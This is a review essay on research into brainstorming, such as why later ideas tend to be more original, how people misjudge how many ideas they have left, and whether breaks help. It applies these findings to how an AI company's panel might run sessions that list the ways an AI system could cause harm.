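In *Semantic search during divergent thinking* (2017), Richard Hass gave people two minutes each to list uses for a brick and a bottle. Their pace slowed as it does when people search memory, but their answers formed fewer clusters than lists of animals usually do and tended to drift away from close associates of the object. Hass suggests that people explore more in this task instead of exhausting one region of memory after another. The associative account predicts the drift, but the scarcity of clusters fits poorly with the simple view that people finish one category before moving to the next.

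If early ideas are unoriginal because people remember them, originality should rise less in a task that offers little to remember. Hass and Beaty (2018), in *Use or Consequences*, tested this with 67 people recruited online. Participants listed uses for three objects, and they also listed what would happen if people no longer needed sleep, if people became 12 inches tall, or if gravity ceased to exist. The consequences task is closer to threat discovery, where a team asks what would follow if an AI system behaved in a certain way. People took slightly longer to give a first consequence than a first use, and in three minutes they gave an average of 8.4 consequences, compared with 9.7 uses.

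The consequences started about half a point more creative on a five-point scale, but improved at the same rate as the uses. A store of familiar uses therefore can't fully explain why ideas improve. Hass and Beaty conclude that remote association may be central to both tasks. The difference in starting level is less certain, because the raters used a different scale for each task and the one for consequences rewarded detail.

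The pace also fell more gradually for two of the three scenarios than for the brick. By the median estimates, someone listing uses for a brick would have given 97% of their eventual total after three minutes, while someone imagining 12-inch people would have given 83% and had about two ideas left. Questions about consequences may therefore need more time than questions about objects, though the formula was fitted to only three minutes of data.

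In both tasks, a longer pause tended to precede an idea that was less similar to the last one. Perhaps the person had abandoned one line of thought and was looking for another, or perhaps activation was taking longer to reach a more remote idea. Either way, a pause in a session can come just before a change of direction.

### Instructions that bring original ideas forward

The two accounts lead to different advice. If later ideas are more unusual because more time has passed, the chair should allow enough time and leave people alone, though the early levelling-off with the brick suggests that a single question may need only minutes. If they are more unusual because people switch strategies, the chair should be able to get such ideas sooner by telling people to stop relying on memory and try something else.

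Asking for originality helps somewhat. Hass and Beaty report that people told to be creative give fewer but higher-rated ideas than people told to give as many as possible. More intelligent people seem to benefit more from the instruction. It doesn't remove the serial order effect, which appeared in Beaty and Silvia's experiment even though they had told their students to be creative.

Hass and Beaty also describe an experiment in which Xu told participants, at one stage, to give only uses that were new to them. They produced fewer ideas than in a stage where they gave uses they already knew, but the ideas were more original and came at a steadier pace. The initial burst was smaller, as one would expect if it consists largely of memories.

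Psychologists at the University of Illinois at Chicago tested a more specific instruction. They gave 144 students three minutes to list creative uses for a car tyre. Some saw a list of five common uses, including a tyre swing and a flower planter, and an instruction to avoid them. Others saw the list without the instruction, received only a general instruction to avoid ideas that other people might think of, or received neither the list nor an instruction to avoid ideas. The researchers counted an idea as original if it made up no more than 1% of all answers.

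Only the list combined with the instruction made a clear difference. In the same three minutes, the group given both produced more original ideas than the other three groups (Cohen's *d* = 0.58, a medium-sized effect) and about as many ideas in total. These students gave original ideas early, and the chance of another still rose with each idea, at about the same rate as in the group with no list and no instruction. Naming the obvious answers therefore brought original ideas forward without reducing the later improvement, so some of that improvement must come from something other than giving the most common answers first.

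The benefit disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 144 other students and showed the common uses in photographs. Students who saw the photographs without a warning gave fewer original ideas than those who saw nothing. This is an example of fixation, in which familiar or recently seen ideas keep other kinds from coming to mind. The warning only brought originality back to about the normal level. Neither group that saw photographs improved reliably from early to late ideas.

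An experiment by Ezzat and colleagues in 2017 is closer to what a chair might do, which is to ask people to change category rather than avoid five named answers. Participants had to find ways of dropping an egg from a building without breaking it, and some were told to "search for another path" whenever they gave a common kind of idea. Those who got the prompt produced fewer typical solutions. That supports prompting people to switch, although a list with fewer typical solutions need not contain more good ones.

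For the team at the AI company, these results suggest first listing the known threat routes in words, then asking for routes not on the list. Unlike the students, the team has to keep the obvious answers for assessment, and the list records them while showing everyone what to avoid. When ideas slow down, the chair could use the strategy of taking the object apart and ask separately about the hospital system's demand forecasts, its supplier records and its rules for approving an order. None of these experiments tested this with threats, but it takes only a few minutes, and the team can count how many new routes each prompt produces.

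## Studies of how well people judge that they have run out

A chair who has no other guide will probably end a session by asking whether anyone has more to add. To answer well, people need to know roughly how many more ideas they would have and how good those ideas would be. Since 2015 psychologists have tested both judgments, usually by interrupting people partway through a task, asking for a forecast and then having them continue. The forecasts are mostly too low, but this alone doesn't show that people stop too soon, which also depends on the value of the extra ideas.

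### Forecasts of how many ideas remain

In *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance*, Lucas and Nordgren (2015) first asked 24 Northwestern University students, in the week before Thanksgiving, to spend ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at the holiday dinner. The students listed 21.8 ideas on average, then predicted that they would find 9.8 more in another ten minutes. They found 15.0. Online raters, who saw the ideas in random order, scored the second batch as slightly more original, at 1.88 against 1.76 on a three-point scale.

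The students were right that they would slow down, but they expected their pace to fall by 55% and it fell by 31%. If output tails off as it does when people search their memories, with each period yielding a constant fraction of the one before, the forecasts imply that the average student would eventually reach about 40 ideas. The actual counts imply about 70. By that reckoning the students thought they were more than halfway through their ideas when they were less than a third of the way. (This stretches two data points a long way, so the totals are only a rough guide to the size of the mistake.)

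Even so, the number of unusual ideas may well have dropped in the second ten minutes. With 31% fewer ideas overall, each one would have had to be about 45% more likely to be unusual for that number to stay the same. Someone can underestimate how many ideas they have left and still be right that their most productive minutes are over.

Lucas and Nordgren next tested whether the error is specific to creative work. They asked 647 people online to do one of six tasks for four minutes, make a forecast and then continue for another four. A separate group had rated three of the tasks (listing uses for a box, writing slogans and making words from letters) as needing creative thinking and the other three as needing less of it.

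| Task | First period | Forecast for the second | Actual second period | Actual above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday food and drink (students) | 21.8 | 9.8 | 15.0 | 53% |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 12.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 | 62% |
| Making words from seven letters | 29.7 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 88% |
| Advertising slogans | 7.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 32% |
| Adding up the letter values of words | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 15% |
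| Arithmetic story problems | 4.3 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 12% |
| Word search | 16.0 | 10.3 | 11.3 | 10% |

People underestimated themselves much more on the creative tasks than on the routine ones. This is probably not just because they misjudge any task on which output falls. Output fell on only one of the three routine tasks, the word search, but it fell there by 29%, almost as much as in the Thanksgiving study, and people's forecasts were still nearly right.

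The six tasks differ in many other ways, so Lucas and Nordgren also ran one task in two versions. They asked 199 people for foods or drinks that use peanut butter in either a "creative" or a "common" way. People worked for two minutes, forecast how many more ideas they would produce in another two, and then continued. In the creative version they expected 2.5 more ideas and produced 4.3. In the common version they expected 2.8 and produced 3.5. In another experiment, people who made no forecast produced as many uses for a box in the second period as people who did, about 8.7 in each group, so making a forecast doesn't seem to spur people to beat it.

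### Felt difficulty

Lucas and Nordgren attribute the error to how creative thinking feels. Most attempts to think of an idea fail, because the idea is already on the list, doesn't suit the question or never fully forms. People also have little sense of whether they are close to another idea. The work therefore feels hard throughout, and people take the difficulty as a sign that few ideas are left.

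To test this, the researchers gave some people word puzzles (such as finding the word that goes with "manners", "round" and "tennis", which is "table") and others arithmetic problems. After four minutes, everyone rated how hard it had been to find solutions. On the puzzles, people expected to solve 6.3 more on average but solved 8.7, and those who had found it harder underestimated themselves by more. The correlation was 0.25, so felt difficulty accounts for about 6% of the variation in the error. The correlation for arithmetic was 0.04, but with 149 people, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. Felt difficulty is a plausible explanation for the underestimates, but there must be other causes too.

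In a further analysis in the same paper, felt difficulty had a correlation of −0.54 with how much people predicted they would produce and −0.24 with how much they went on to produce. People who were struggling tended to produce less afterwards, but they gave their difficulty too much weight when forecasting. A chair who dismisses every complaint that the ideas have dried up would therefore be ignoring a real warning sign.

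Difficulty is also a poor guide to quality. In an experiment in *The Role of Creative Mindsets* (2025), participants asked for 14 or more ideas found the task harder than those asked for seven, but their ideas were more original on average (2.65 against 2.50, *d* = 0.47). The researchers think difficulty pushes people into more analytical thinking. That may be so, but longer lists also contain more late ideas, and the serial order effect alone would raise their average originality.

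### Forecasts by experienced people

All these participants were students or online workers with no special knowledge of the task. Lucas and Nordgren therefore recruited 45 performers with a median of seven years' experience from SketchFest, a large American sketch comedy festival. Their task was to write endings for a scene in which four people are laughing, two of them high-five, everyone stops at once and somebody speaks. The performers wrote an average of 6.4 endings in four minutes. They then expected to write 5.3 more, and wrote 6.1 more.

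Lucas and Nordgren present this as evidence that experts make the same mistake, and they do, but the mistake was small. The performers produced 14% more endings than they forecast, about the same margin as people doing arithmetic, and the gap could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1.4 endings. Nobody gave the scene to non-performers, so it isn't clear whether experience or the task itself made the forecasts better. Among the performers, years of experience made no detectable difference. Specialists listing threat routes are probably more like the performers than like students thinking of dinner ideas, so their forecasts may need only a slight correction.

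### The creative cliff illusion

Lucas and Nordgren later studied the quality of ideas rather than their number in *The creative cliff illusion* (2020). Across eight studies, people consistently expected their creativity to drop during a session (the "cliff" of the title), but it held steady or improved. One of the studies ran over several days, and people in it made the same mistake.

Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021), an article from Nordgren's business school, describes some of the studies. In one, 165 people who had worked for charities forecast how creative they would be in each minute of a five-minute task. They then listed ways for a charity to increase donations, with a chance to win $50 for every idea. They forecast a decline, but independent raters scored their ideas as more creative as the minutes passed. Another 191 people did the same task but judged their creativity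 afterwards, and even then they thought their later ideas were less creative. Lucas and Nordgren explain this by arguing that people confuse how creative an idea is with how easily it came.

This is good evidence that people expect a fall that doesn't happen, but much weaker evidence that they are missing a large improvement, because Barbot and colleagues could attribute so little of the variation in originality to an idea's position. A forecast of no change would have been nearly right. In a study of 163 people, those whose jobs often called for creative work made roughly that forecast for the five minutes, while the rest expected their creativity to drop. Kellogg Insight describes even the level forecast as too pessimistic, but the difference between level and slightly rising hardly matters for deciding when to stop.

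Telling people about the illusion also reduced it. The person chairing a session could do that in one sentence at the start, and it would do no harm even if it didn't help.

### Recognising originality in a finished idea

In another group of experiments, researchers ask people about each idea as they produce it, and the results seem at first to contradict the creative cliff. In *You may be more original than you think*, Sidi, Torgovitsky and colleagues (2020) had people list uses for everyday objects and estimate, after each use, what percentage of the other participants would think of it too. The researchers then compared these estimates with the true percentages. People underestimated their originality throughout the task, which one of the researchers, writing for INSEAD Knowledge, attributes to a belief that other people think as we do. But participants correctly rated their later ideas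 as more original than their earlier ones.

The same sort of person, then, expects creativity to fall but recognises that late ideas are rarer. The wording of the question might explain this, because creativity includes usefulness and people may suspect that their later ideas are less workable, as judges found with the Mexican students' business proposals. People may also find it easier to judge one idea in front of them than to sum up a minute's work, of which they remember the effort best. The timing of the question can't explain the difference, because Lucas and Nordgren's participants got it wrong even when looking back. Whichever explanation is right, a chair would probably learn more by pointing to the last few entries and asking how many other teams would have listed them than by asking whether the session is still creative.

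In *The Role of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue*, Kenett, Gooz and Ackerman (2023) reanalysed two of the earlier experiments and ran a new one with 252 people and nine objects. In the new experiment, an idea's position in the list predicted how original its author thought it was more strongly than it predicted how rare it was, so people gave late ideas too much credit for being late. In the earlier experiments, people gave position about the right weight. The bias may therefore depend on details such as the example answers in the instructions, which were shorter in the new experiment. This bias is in how people rate late ideas relative to early ones. People generally underrate their originality, so they could favour a late idea over an early one and still think it more common than it is.

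The same experiments show that people's opinions of their ideas only loosely match how original the ideas are. When Kenett and colleagues put unusual examples in the instructions, average originality rose from 78.6 to 82.0 on a scale where 100 means that nobody else had the idea, but people didn't rate themselves as more original. Sidi and colleagues found that praise or criticism during a practice round changed how original people thought they were, but not how original they actually were. A chair who keeps praising a flagging panel may therefore make it more confident without improving its ideas.

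Sudden insight can also mislead. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026), in *The Aha! Glow*, reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks, noted whether it had come as an "Aha!" moment, and rated it from 1 to 7. They rated the same ideas again six months later. The writers' ratings of their Aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while ratings of their other ideas rose from 3.95 to 4.33. The physicists' ratings rose for both kinds of idea. *The Aha! Glow* suggests that this is because physicists can often check an idea against a right answer, whereas writers have only the feeling to go by. However, writers and physicists differ in many other ways, and participants were rating their own ideas both times.

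A second study avoided some of these problems by giving both kinds of task to the same 100 people. On the alternate uses task, independent judges rated ideas somewhat higher when they came with a stronger feeling of insight, but that feeling was linked far more strongly to people's own ratings. McGuinness and colleagues also cite an experiment in which about a quarter of the uses people gave came with an Aha, typically after a longer pause. Pauses lengthen as a session goes on, so late ideas may be especially likely to come with this feeling. That would fit the overrating of late ideas in Kenett and colleagues' experiment, though nobody has yet shown that the two are connected. Threat routes fall somewhere between the writers' problems and the physicists', because the team can check some of the steps against the system, but often no one can say for certain whether the whole sequence would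 lead to harm.

### Predicting which questions and people will be original

A team that splits its time among narrower questions has to guess which one to work on next. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a similar guess in *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking*. They gave 32 students in Beijing 30 seconds to rank ten objects by how well they expected to do on each, then two minutes per object to name as many unusual uses as they could. When a student's results differed between two objects, the ranking had the pair in the right order about 59% of the time for the number of uses, 57% for the number of categories and 44% for originality. The originality figure was not statistically different from chance.

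The result for originality is less reliable than it looks. The students ranked their expected creative performance only once, and Sun and colleagues compared that ranking with each score, so nobody forecast originality by itself. Rarity among 32 people is also a noisy measure of originality. But even the forecasts that beat chance did so by very little, so it would be unwise to drop a question such as billing because nobody expects to think of much.

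A chair also can't simply rely on the members who consider themselves creative. Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues (2024), in *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, asked 425 people in one study and 317 in another to rate their own creativity before and after listing uses for objects. These self-ratings correlated with judges' ratings of each person's three best ideas at between 0.14 and 0.24 before the task and between 0.23 and 0.32 after it. Doing the task seems to help a little, but self-ratings still account for at most about a tenth of the variation in judges' ratings. The studies found no strong evidence that the least creative people judge themselves worst, so discounting the weaker members' opinions wouldn't solve the problem.

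### Whether people stop too soon

Nordgren's advice, as quoted in Kellogg Insight, is "If you're struggling, keep going". This rests on the assumption that people who underestimate how many ideas they have left will also stop too early, which happens only if the error changes their decision. The Thanksgiving students expected about ten more ideas in ten minutes and would have got 15. Someone who thought five ideas were worth ten minutes would have carried on anyway, and someone who wanted at least 20 would have been right to stop. The low forecast leads to a wrong decision only for people whose minimum is between ten and 15.

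Most of the experiments did not make participants pay for more time. The main exception is the last of the 2015 studies, in which Lucas and Nordgren paid people two cents for each way they could think of to increase donations to a cancer charity. After four minutes, 91 people could either pay a fee to continue for another four minutes or switch to an unrelated task that earned nothing extra. The researchers told them that earlier participants had averaged five more ideas, worth ten cents. At a fee of one cent, 30% declined to continue, compared with 62% at six cents. People who had found the first four minutes hard were more likely to decline, even after allowing for how many ideas they had produced.

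Those who declined earned 17 cents on average, against 30 cents for a comparison group that had to continue. Lucas and Nordgren conclude that 46% of the participants may have persisted too little. The comparison can't establish what those who declined would have earned by continuing, because people who expected to do badly could leave, while everyone in the comparison group had to continue. The stakes were also tiny. After the higher fee, an average performer stood to gain four cents for four minutes' work, or 60 cents an hour. Continuing took no extra time, since the other task also lasted four minutes, but doing something less tiring might easily have been worth four cents.

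These people declined to continue even though they knew how many ideas others had found. Perhaps they expected to do worse than average, or perhaps they just didn't want to go on. If they didn't want to go on, better forecasts would not have changed their minds.

The caption contest in the 2020 paper is closer to a real session because people could choose when to stop. Students and alumni of the training programme at The Second City, an improvisation theatre, had up to 15 minutes to write captions for a cartoon, with a first prize of $150. Three professional comedians judged the 91 submissions for novelty and funniness. Entrants also rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "People tend to generate their best ideas first". Those who agreed more wrote fewer captions, and fewer that the judges rated highly creative. In *Expect Good Ideas to Come Late*, Utley quotes a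 BBC report that each extra point of agreement went with 18% fewer highly creative captions, and that people who believed their best ideas came first spent less time on the task.

This is a correlation, and it has other plausible explanations. Some people's best jokes may really come first, in which case their belief is accurate and they lose little by stopping. Less keen writers might both agree with the statements and write less. And anyone who writes fewer captions will tend to have fewer excellent ones, even if each caption is just as good. An experiment that changed the belief of randomly chosen writers and then counted everyone's excellent captions would separate these possibilities. The contest makes it likely that some people give up with good ideas still to come, but it doesn't show how many people do or how much they lose by it.

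### Asking a tired panel whether it has finished

When panel members tell their chair that they have finished, they are partly judging what is left, but they are also responding to how hard the last few minutes felt and, after two hours, to a wish to go home. The experiments support some scepticism about such answers, but they didn't test tired people. The tasks in the 2015 paper lasted between four and 20 minutes in all, and a time limit ended the first period while most participants presumably still had ideas coming. Someone who has been silent for five minutes knows more about whether they have run out than someone who is stopped while still producing ideas. Difficulty late in the second hour may also predict what will follow better than difficulty in the fourth minute, because some of it will come from actually running out of ideas. Nordgren's suggestion that a team might have each member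 put in another hour and come back the next week goes well beyond what a five-minute task can support.

It is more useful to ask each person how many new threat routes they expect to add in the next ten minutes. If members write the number down privately, the first person to say "none" won't settle it for everyone. The panel then works for those ten minutes and the chair counts the new routes. If the members forecast two routes in total and found five, the chair has good reason to doubt them the next time they say they are done. If they forecast two and found one, their judgment is probably sound enough to act on. There is no standard correction in the published results, because the Thanksgiving students' forecasts would need raising by about half and the comedians' by about a seventh.

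The panel should also avoid picking its best routes at the end of the session, when the latest ones may seem better than they are. Someone who wasn't in the room could read the whole list in shuffled order, as the raters did in the Thanksgiving study, and judge each route without knowing when it came up or how pleased its author was with it.

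## Experiments with breaks and return sessions

A panel that feels it has run out of ideas can take a break or meet again another day, instead of stopping for good or pressing on. Psychologists use the term incubation for setting a problem aside and returning to it later. Graham Wallas included it in his 1926 account of creative thinking, and stories of people finding answers in the bath are much older. These stories can't show that incubation works, because people rarely record the times when a break produced nothing.

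### Equal working time

In the standard experiment, some people work on a problem, turn to something else and then come back to it, while others work straight through. Suppose everyone lists uses for a brick, and the break group works for ten minutes, stops for five and works for another ten. The comparison group should then work for 20 minutes without a break. If it stopped after ten, the break group would have more ideas simply because it had spent twice as long on the task.

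Researchers also have to keep people from working on the task during the break. Anyone who spends those five minutes thinking about bricks has worked for 25 minutes. In most experiments, researchers therefore fill the break with another task, and in some they don't tell people that they will be coming back.

A psychologist testing breaks needs to give both groups equal working time, but someone chairing a meeting has to count the break too. In the example, both groups worked for 20 minutes, but the break group's session lasted 25. At a steady one idea a minute, people who worked through all 25 minutes would list 25 uses. The break group would have ten uses before the break and would need 15 in the last ten minutes, a 50% faster pace, to match them. A break can therefore improve results in an experiment and still leave a meeting with fewer ideas than working straight through. With an overnight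 gap, members get on with other work in the meantime, and the drawback is the trouble of assembling them twice.

### Rest, forgetting and unconscious work

Psychologists have three main explanations for why a break might help. The first is that people come back rested. The second is that they forget the ideas they were stuck on. For example, a team that has spent 20 minutes on ordering errors keeps thinking of more ordering errors, but after a break those are less fresh in their minds. (With a language model, a program can remove the earlier ideas entirely by leaving them out of the next prompt.) The third is that people keep working on the problem unconsciously during the break.

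These explanations lead to different predictions, which matter to anyone planning a break.

| Explanation | Who should gain | Best kind of break | Does a new question benefit as well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | Tired people | A restful one | Yes |
| Forgetting | People stuck on familiar or recently seen ideas | Anything that takes their minds off those ideas | Little, if at all |
| Unconscious work | Anyone who has already worked on the problem | One that leaves some mental capacity free | No |

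More than one of these explanations could be true. A break late in a two-hour meeting might help mostly by letting people rest, but a break in a ten-minute laboratory task probably can't, because hardly anyone is tired yet.

### The average benefit

Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined the results of 117 studies and found a fairly small average benefit from taking a break (Cohen's *d* of about 0.3). The benefit was roughly twice as large for open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for an object. People also gained more when they had worked longer before the break and when they did something undemanding during it.

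All three explanations can account for the effect of longer preparation, because someone who has worked for longer is more tired and more set in one way of thinking, and has given the mind more to work on. The advantage of undemanding breaks, however, counts somewhat against the forgetting explanation, since a hard task should stop a person thinking about bricks at least as well as an easy one.

A newer analysis found a different result on that point. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, pooled 195 results from 52 studies of creative tasks. The average benefit was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53), and it was about the same however demanding the break was. It did depend on whether people had seen misleading cues, as the forgetting account would predict. However, the direction of that difference is unclear, because the abstract describes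 the effect with misleading cues as "stronger and more negative" and then credits incubation with encouraging unconventional thinking.

The students in Beaty and Silvia's study averaged 13.6 uses for a brick. Given the spread in their scores, a benefit of 0.39 standard deviations would add about 2.6 uses, or 19%, in the same working time.

Both averages may well be too high if experiments in which the break did nothing went unpublished, and confidence intervals don't account for that. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance* (Sio and Lortie-Forgues, 2024) combined 169 studies of creativity training and found an average benefit of 0.53, which fell to about 0.3 after adjustment for publication bias. The median study had only 53 participants, whereas an experiment needs about 175 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. Research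 on incubation may not be biased to the same degree. If it were, Liu and colleagues' 0.39 would shrink to a little over 0.2, or perhaps 11% more uses for a brick.

Recent studies that found no benefit make some shrinkage more plausible. Kazemian, Borhani and colleagues reported one such result in *Some Effects of Sex and Culture on Creativity, No Effect of Incubation* (2024). Others failed to replicate the benefit found in the field's best-known experiment (Baird and colleagues, 2012).

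### Mind wandering and return to the same object

Baird and colleagues had people list unusual uses for objects, then return to the same objects after one of several kinds of break or no break. Only people who did an easy task during the break improved. Those who sat quietly or did a harder task did not. Baird and colleagues proposed that an easy task lets the mind drift back to the problem. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (Du, Gordon and Tolmie, 2025) reviews this result and what followed.

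If rest were the main reason breaks help, the people who sat quietly should have gained at least as much as anyone, so the result favours unconscious work, or at least half-conscious musing. But Steindorf and colleagues and Murray and colleagues later used a similar easy task and found no advantage afterwards. Smeekens and Kane interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking about, and found no relationship between mind-wandering and later performance. Teng and Lien compared the easy task with a focused-breathing exercise and with no break. The breathing group did better than the easy-task group, which got no benefit from its break.

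Du and colleagues ran their own test with 85 students and employees in China. Participants spent six minutes listing uses for a brick and a plastic bottle. For about the next 15 minutes, they watched words on a screen and reported whether each matched a target word. They then had 12 minutes to list uses for four objects: the brick and the bottle again, plus newspapers and a pair of chopsticks. Since everyone was equally rested by then, a larger gain on the brick and the bottle would suggest that the break had helped specifically with the objects they had already worked on.

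People gave more answers than they had at the start, with a larger gain for the familiar objects (*d* = 1.03) than for the new ones (*d* = 0.47). The difference between the gains was modest but reliable, at 0.30. Original answers, defined as those that fewer than 20% of participants gave, also rose, by 1.10 for the familiar objects and 0.52 for the new ones, but the difference between these gains, 0.17, could be due to chance. Du and colleagues conclude that returning to a question increases the number of ideas but not their quality.

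That is a reasonable reading of a weak contrast, since 0.30 and 0.17 are close. Several features of the design make even the larger figure hard to interpret. Nobody worked without a break, so the gains could come from practice. People could divide the 12 minutes as they liked, and may have spent more of them on the brick than on the chopsticks. The published procedure also mentions no rule against repeating earlier answers. If participants wrote down the uses they remembered and then added a few, they would do better on the familiar objects even without incubation. How much people's minds wandered made no difference to any of these gains.

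Better evidence for unconscious work comes from an experiment by Gilhooly and colleagues, also described by Du and colleagues. A break filled with a verbal task helped people more with a spatial creative problem than with a verbal one, and a spatial task had the reverse effect. The forgetting account doesn't predict this difference, because it implies that any absorbing task should help equally. The result makes sense if part of the mind keeps working on the problem and needs capacity that a similar task would use. For a panel that has been talking and writing for an hour, this would favour a walk over reading email, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

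### Breaks after seeing other people's ideas

The strongest support for forgetting comes from three experiments by Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith, which Fradera (2011) describes in *Stuck on your ideas* for the British Psychological Society. Students spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. In one experiment, each student shared a chat window with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner posted between one and 20 typical ideas on common subjects such as transport and food. Students who saw many of these ideas wrote about as many of their own as students who saw few, but their ideas were less novel and covered fewer categories because they kept to the subjects their partner had raised.

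In the final experiment, some students saw typical ideas, but only during the first half of the session. Those who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half than those who carried on without a break, and explored 57% more categories. The break had no effect on students who had seen no typical ideas.

An 86% gain is large enough to make up for the lost time. If the second half lasted ten minutes, working through the five-minute break as well would have given someone 15 minutes, and so at most 50% more ideas at the same pace. Rest does not easily explain these results, because students who had seen no typical ideas had worked for just as long and gained nothing. In word-puzzle experiments that held working time equal, breaks similarly helped only people who had received misleading clues.

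In the earlier experiment, seeing typical ideas reduced the number of categories but had no significant effect on the total number of ideas. It is therefore puzzling that a break nearly doubled that total, since there was no loss to recover. Perhaps students could keep up their pace for a while by listing more ideas about food and transport, and slowed down only when they ran out. Or the 86% may be an overestimate from a single experiment. The increase in categories is easier to explain and is probably the safer finding to rely on. Fradera gives no originality ratings for the ideas that followed the break.

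A threat team is in much the same position as the students with the chat window. Its members have heard or read each other's suggestions for fifty minutes, and they may have started by listing the known threat routes. In the car-tyre experiments, photographs of common uses hindered people unless they came with a warning, so the more of the obvious ideas a team has taken in, the more a break could help.

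A chair can also look for signs of fixation in the list itself. If the last ten entries all concern the ordering system, the team is probably stuck on that subject, and five minutes away from it could help. If the entries are few but scattered over ordering, billing and patient records, there is less fixation for a break to relieve, and the team may have already listed most of what it knows.

### Breaks alone and in company

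Brief breaks have helped less in experiments where researchers did not plant typical ideas. In *Effects of Task Instructions and Brief Breaks on Brainstorming*, Paulus, Nakui and colleagues (2006) tested people who worked alone, either writing their ideas on paper or typing them. Breaks seemed to help those writing on paper a little, possibly because writing by hand is tiring, and helped those typing less or not at all. The researchers also tested extra rules for how to brainstorm, which brought clear benefits under a variety of conditions. A chair with five spare minutes might therefore do better to use them to give clearer instructions than to take a break.

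*Off-task social breaks and group creativity* (Breslin, 2019) reports the experiment that most resembles a meeting out of all of these. It involved 180 students in 36 groups of five. Each group spent ten minutes listing uses for a coat hanger, a sheet of paper or a paper cup, and then five minutes choosing and ranking its best ideas. An experimenter then took the list away. Some groups took a five-minute break and others took none. Every group then had ten more minutes to list new uses for the same object.

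During their breaks, some groups sat in silence with the lights off and their eyes closed. Some sorted toy bricks by colour, with each member responsible for one colour. Others built the tallest tower they could from the bricks, which usually left one or two people doing most of the work.

Breslin measured originality by how often each use appeared across all the groups. Uses became rarer in the second session whatever the groups had done between sessions, but the size of the change varied.

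| Between the two sessions | Average gain in originality |
|---|---|
| Silent rest | 12% |
| Building a tower | 27% |
| No break | 39% |
| Sorting bricks together | 46% |

Breslin's experiment gives some reason to avoid silent breaks, but almost none to think that sociable breaks are better than carrying on. Groups that rested in silence gained significantly less than those that took no break (*p* = 0.029) or sorted bricks (*p* = 0.003). The difference between sorting bricks and taking no break was well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.84), so the figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that breaks in which everyone takes part lead to more original ideas than no break.

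Even the result for silence is less certain than the *p*-values suggest. Groups worked three to a room, and all three took the same kind of break. The 36 groups therefore made up only 12 sittings, three for each row of the table, and a sleepy afternoon or a restless class could have affected three groups at once. Sitting in the dark with eyes shut is also a strange way to spend a break among classmates. Breslin thinks it interrupted members' growing ease with each other, which is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how they interacted.

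The groups without a break were also interrupted. They spent five minutes choosing their favourite ideas and then could no longer see their list, which may have been enough to loosen their thinking. If so, the comparison was between a short interruption and a longer one, and it would understate the effect of a first interruption.

For a chair, the number of ideas matters at least as much as the percentages in the table. Groups produced an average of 26 uses in the first session and 21 in the second. None of the breaks made a detectable difference to that fall, so the groups that took one spent five extra minutes without a detectable gain in ideas. Feasibility also fell, from 3.24 out of 5 to 2.77. Feasible here meant that somebody could use the coat hanger that way in the laboratory, which is much narrower than plausibility in a threat route. Still, originality rose while practicality fell,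 as with the Mexican students' business ideas, and no kind of break prevented the decline.

### Chosen and imposed breaks

Beeftink and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of interruptions and breaks on insight and impasses*, tested whether it matters if people choose when to take a break from a problem. Some participants had to work on each problem without switching, some had to switch to another task at a fixed time, and some could switch whenever they liked. Those who chose when to switch solved more problems and got stuck less often than those who had to switch at a fixed time. Those who switched at a fixed time got stuck less often than those who worked continuously, but they didn't solve more problems.

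These were insight problems, which have one right answer that tends to come suddenly, so the results may not carry over to lists of ideas. Someone stuck on an insight problem has no answer, whereas someone listing threat routes can usually add another mediocre one. But the reason for the result probably applies to both tasks. People who choose when to switch can switch when they are stuck and keep going when they are not.

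Six people in a meeting are unlikely to get stuck at the same moment, so a general break would interrupt most of them. The participants who chose when to take a break spent it working on something else rather than resting. A team can do the same by keeping several questions open, so that a member who runs out of ideas about ordering can move to billing and come back later. The member gets time away from ordering but keeps producing ideas, which avoids the main drawback of a break. This would be a poor remedy for tiredness but a reasonable one for fixation, provided that the questions differ enough for work on one to take the member's mind off the other.

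### Meeting again after ten days

Almost all the breaks in these experiments lasted between five and 20 minutes. Industrial hazard teams often meet more than once, but controlled experiments on what people produce when they return days later are rare. The most useful is one of two that the accounting researchers Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson (2019) report in *Incentivizing the Creative Process*. Participants designed rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for a word or phrase.

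An earlier paper on that experiment, *The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time* (2014), describes the method. Business students had 20 minutes to design as many highly creative puzzles as they could. Some received a flat $25. Others earned between $5 and $45 depending on how many puzzles they produced, regardless of quality. Ten days later they all came to collect their money, expecting nothing else. The researchers then offered everyone another $10 to design the most creative puzzle that came to mind, and said they could design up to ten more puzzles. Independent raters scored each puzzle from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 6 or more as highly creative.

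| Average per person | Flat pay | Pay per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on the first day | 13.50 | 24.15 |
| Highly creative puzzles on the first day | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Puzzles ten days later | 1.92 | 2.74 |
| Highly creative puzzles ten days later | 0.69 | 1.44 |

On the first day, students paid for quantity produced many more puzzles than those on flat pay, but no more good ones. Ten days later, when everyone was on the same terms, the students who had been paid for quantity produced about twice as many highly creative puzzles as those who had received flat pay. In a second experiment, the break was a 20-minute walk with an experimenter, and the advantage again appeared only afterward.

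The experiments can't show that time away improves ideas, because they compare two ways of paying people before a break and have no group that kept working. The University of Texas at Austin press release *To Stoke Creativity, Crank Out Ideas and Then Step Away* therefore goes beyond this evidence when it states that producing many ideas and then resting works much better than either does alone.

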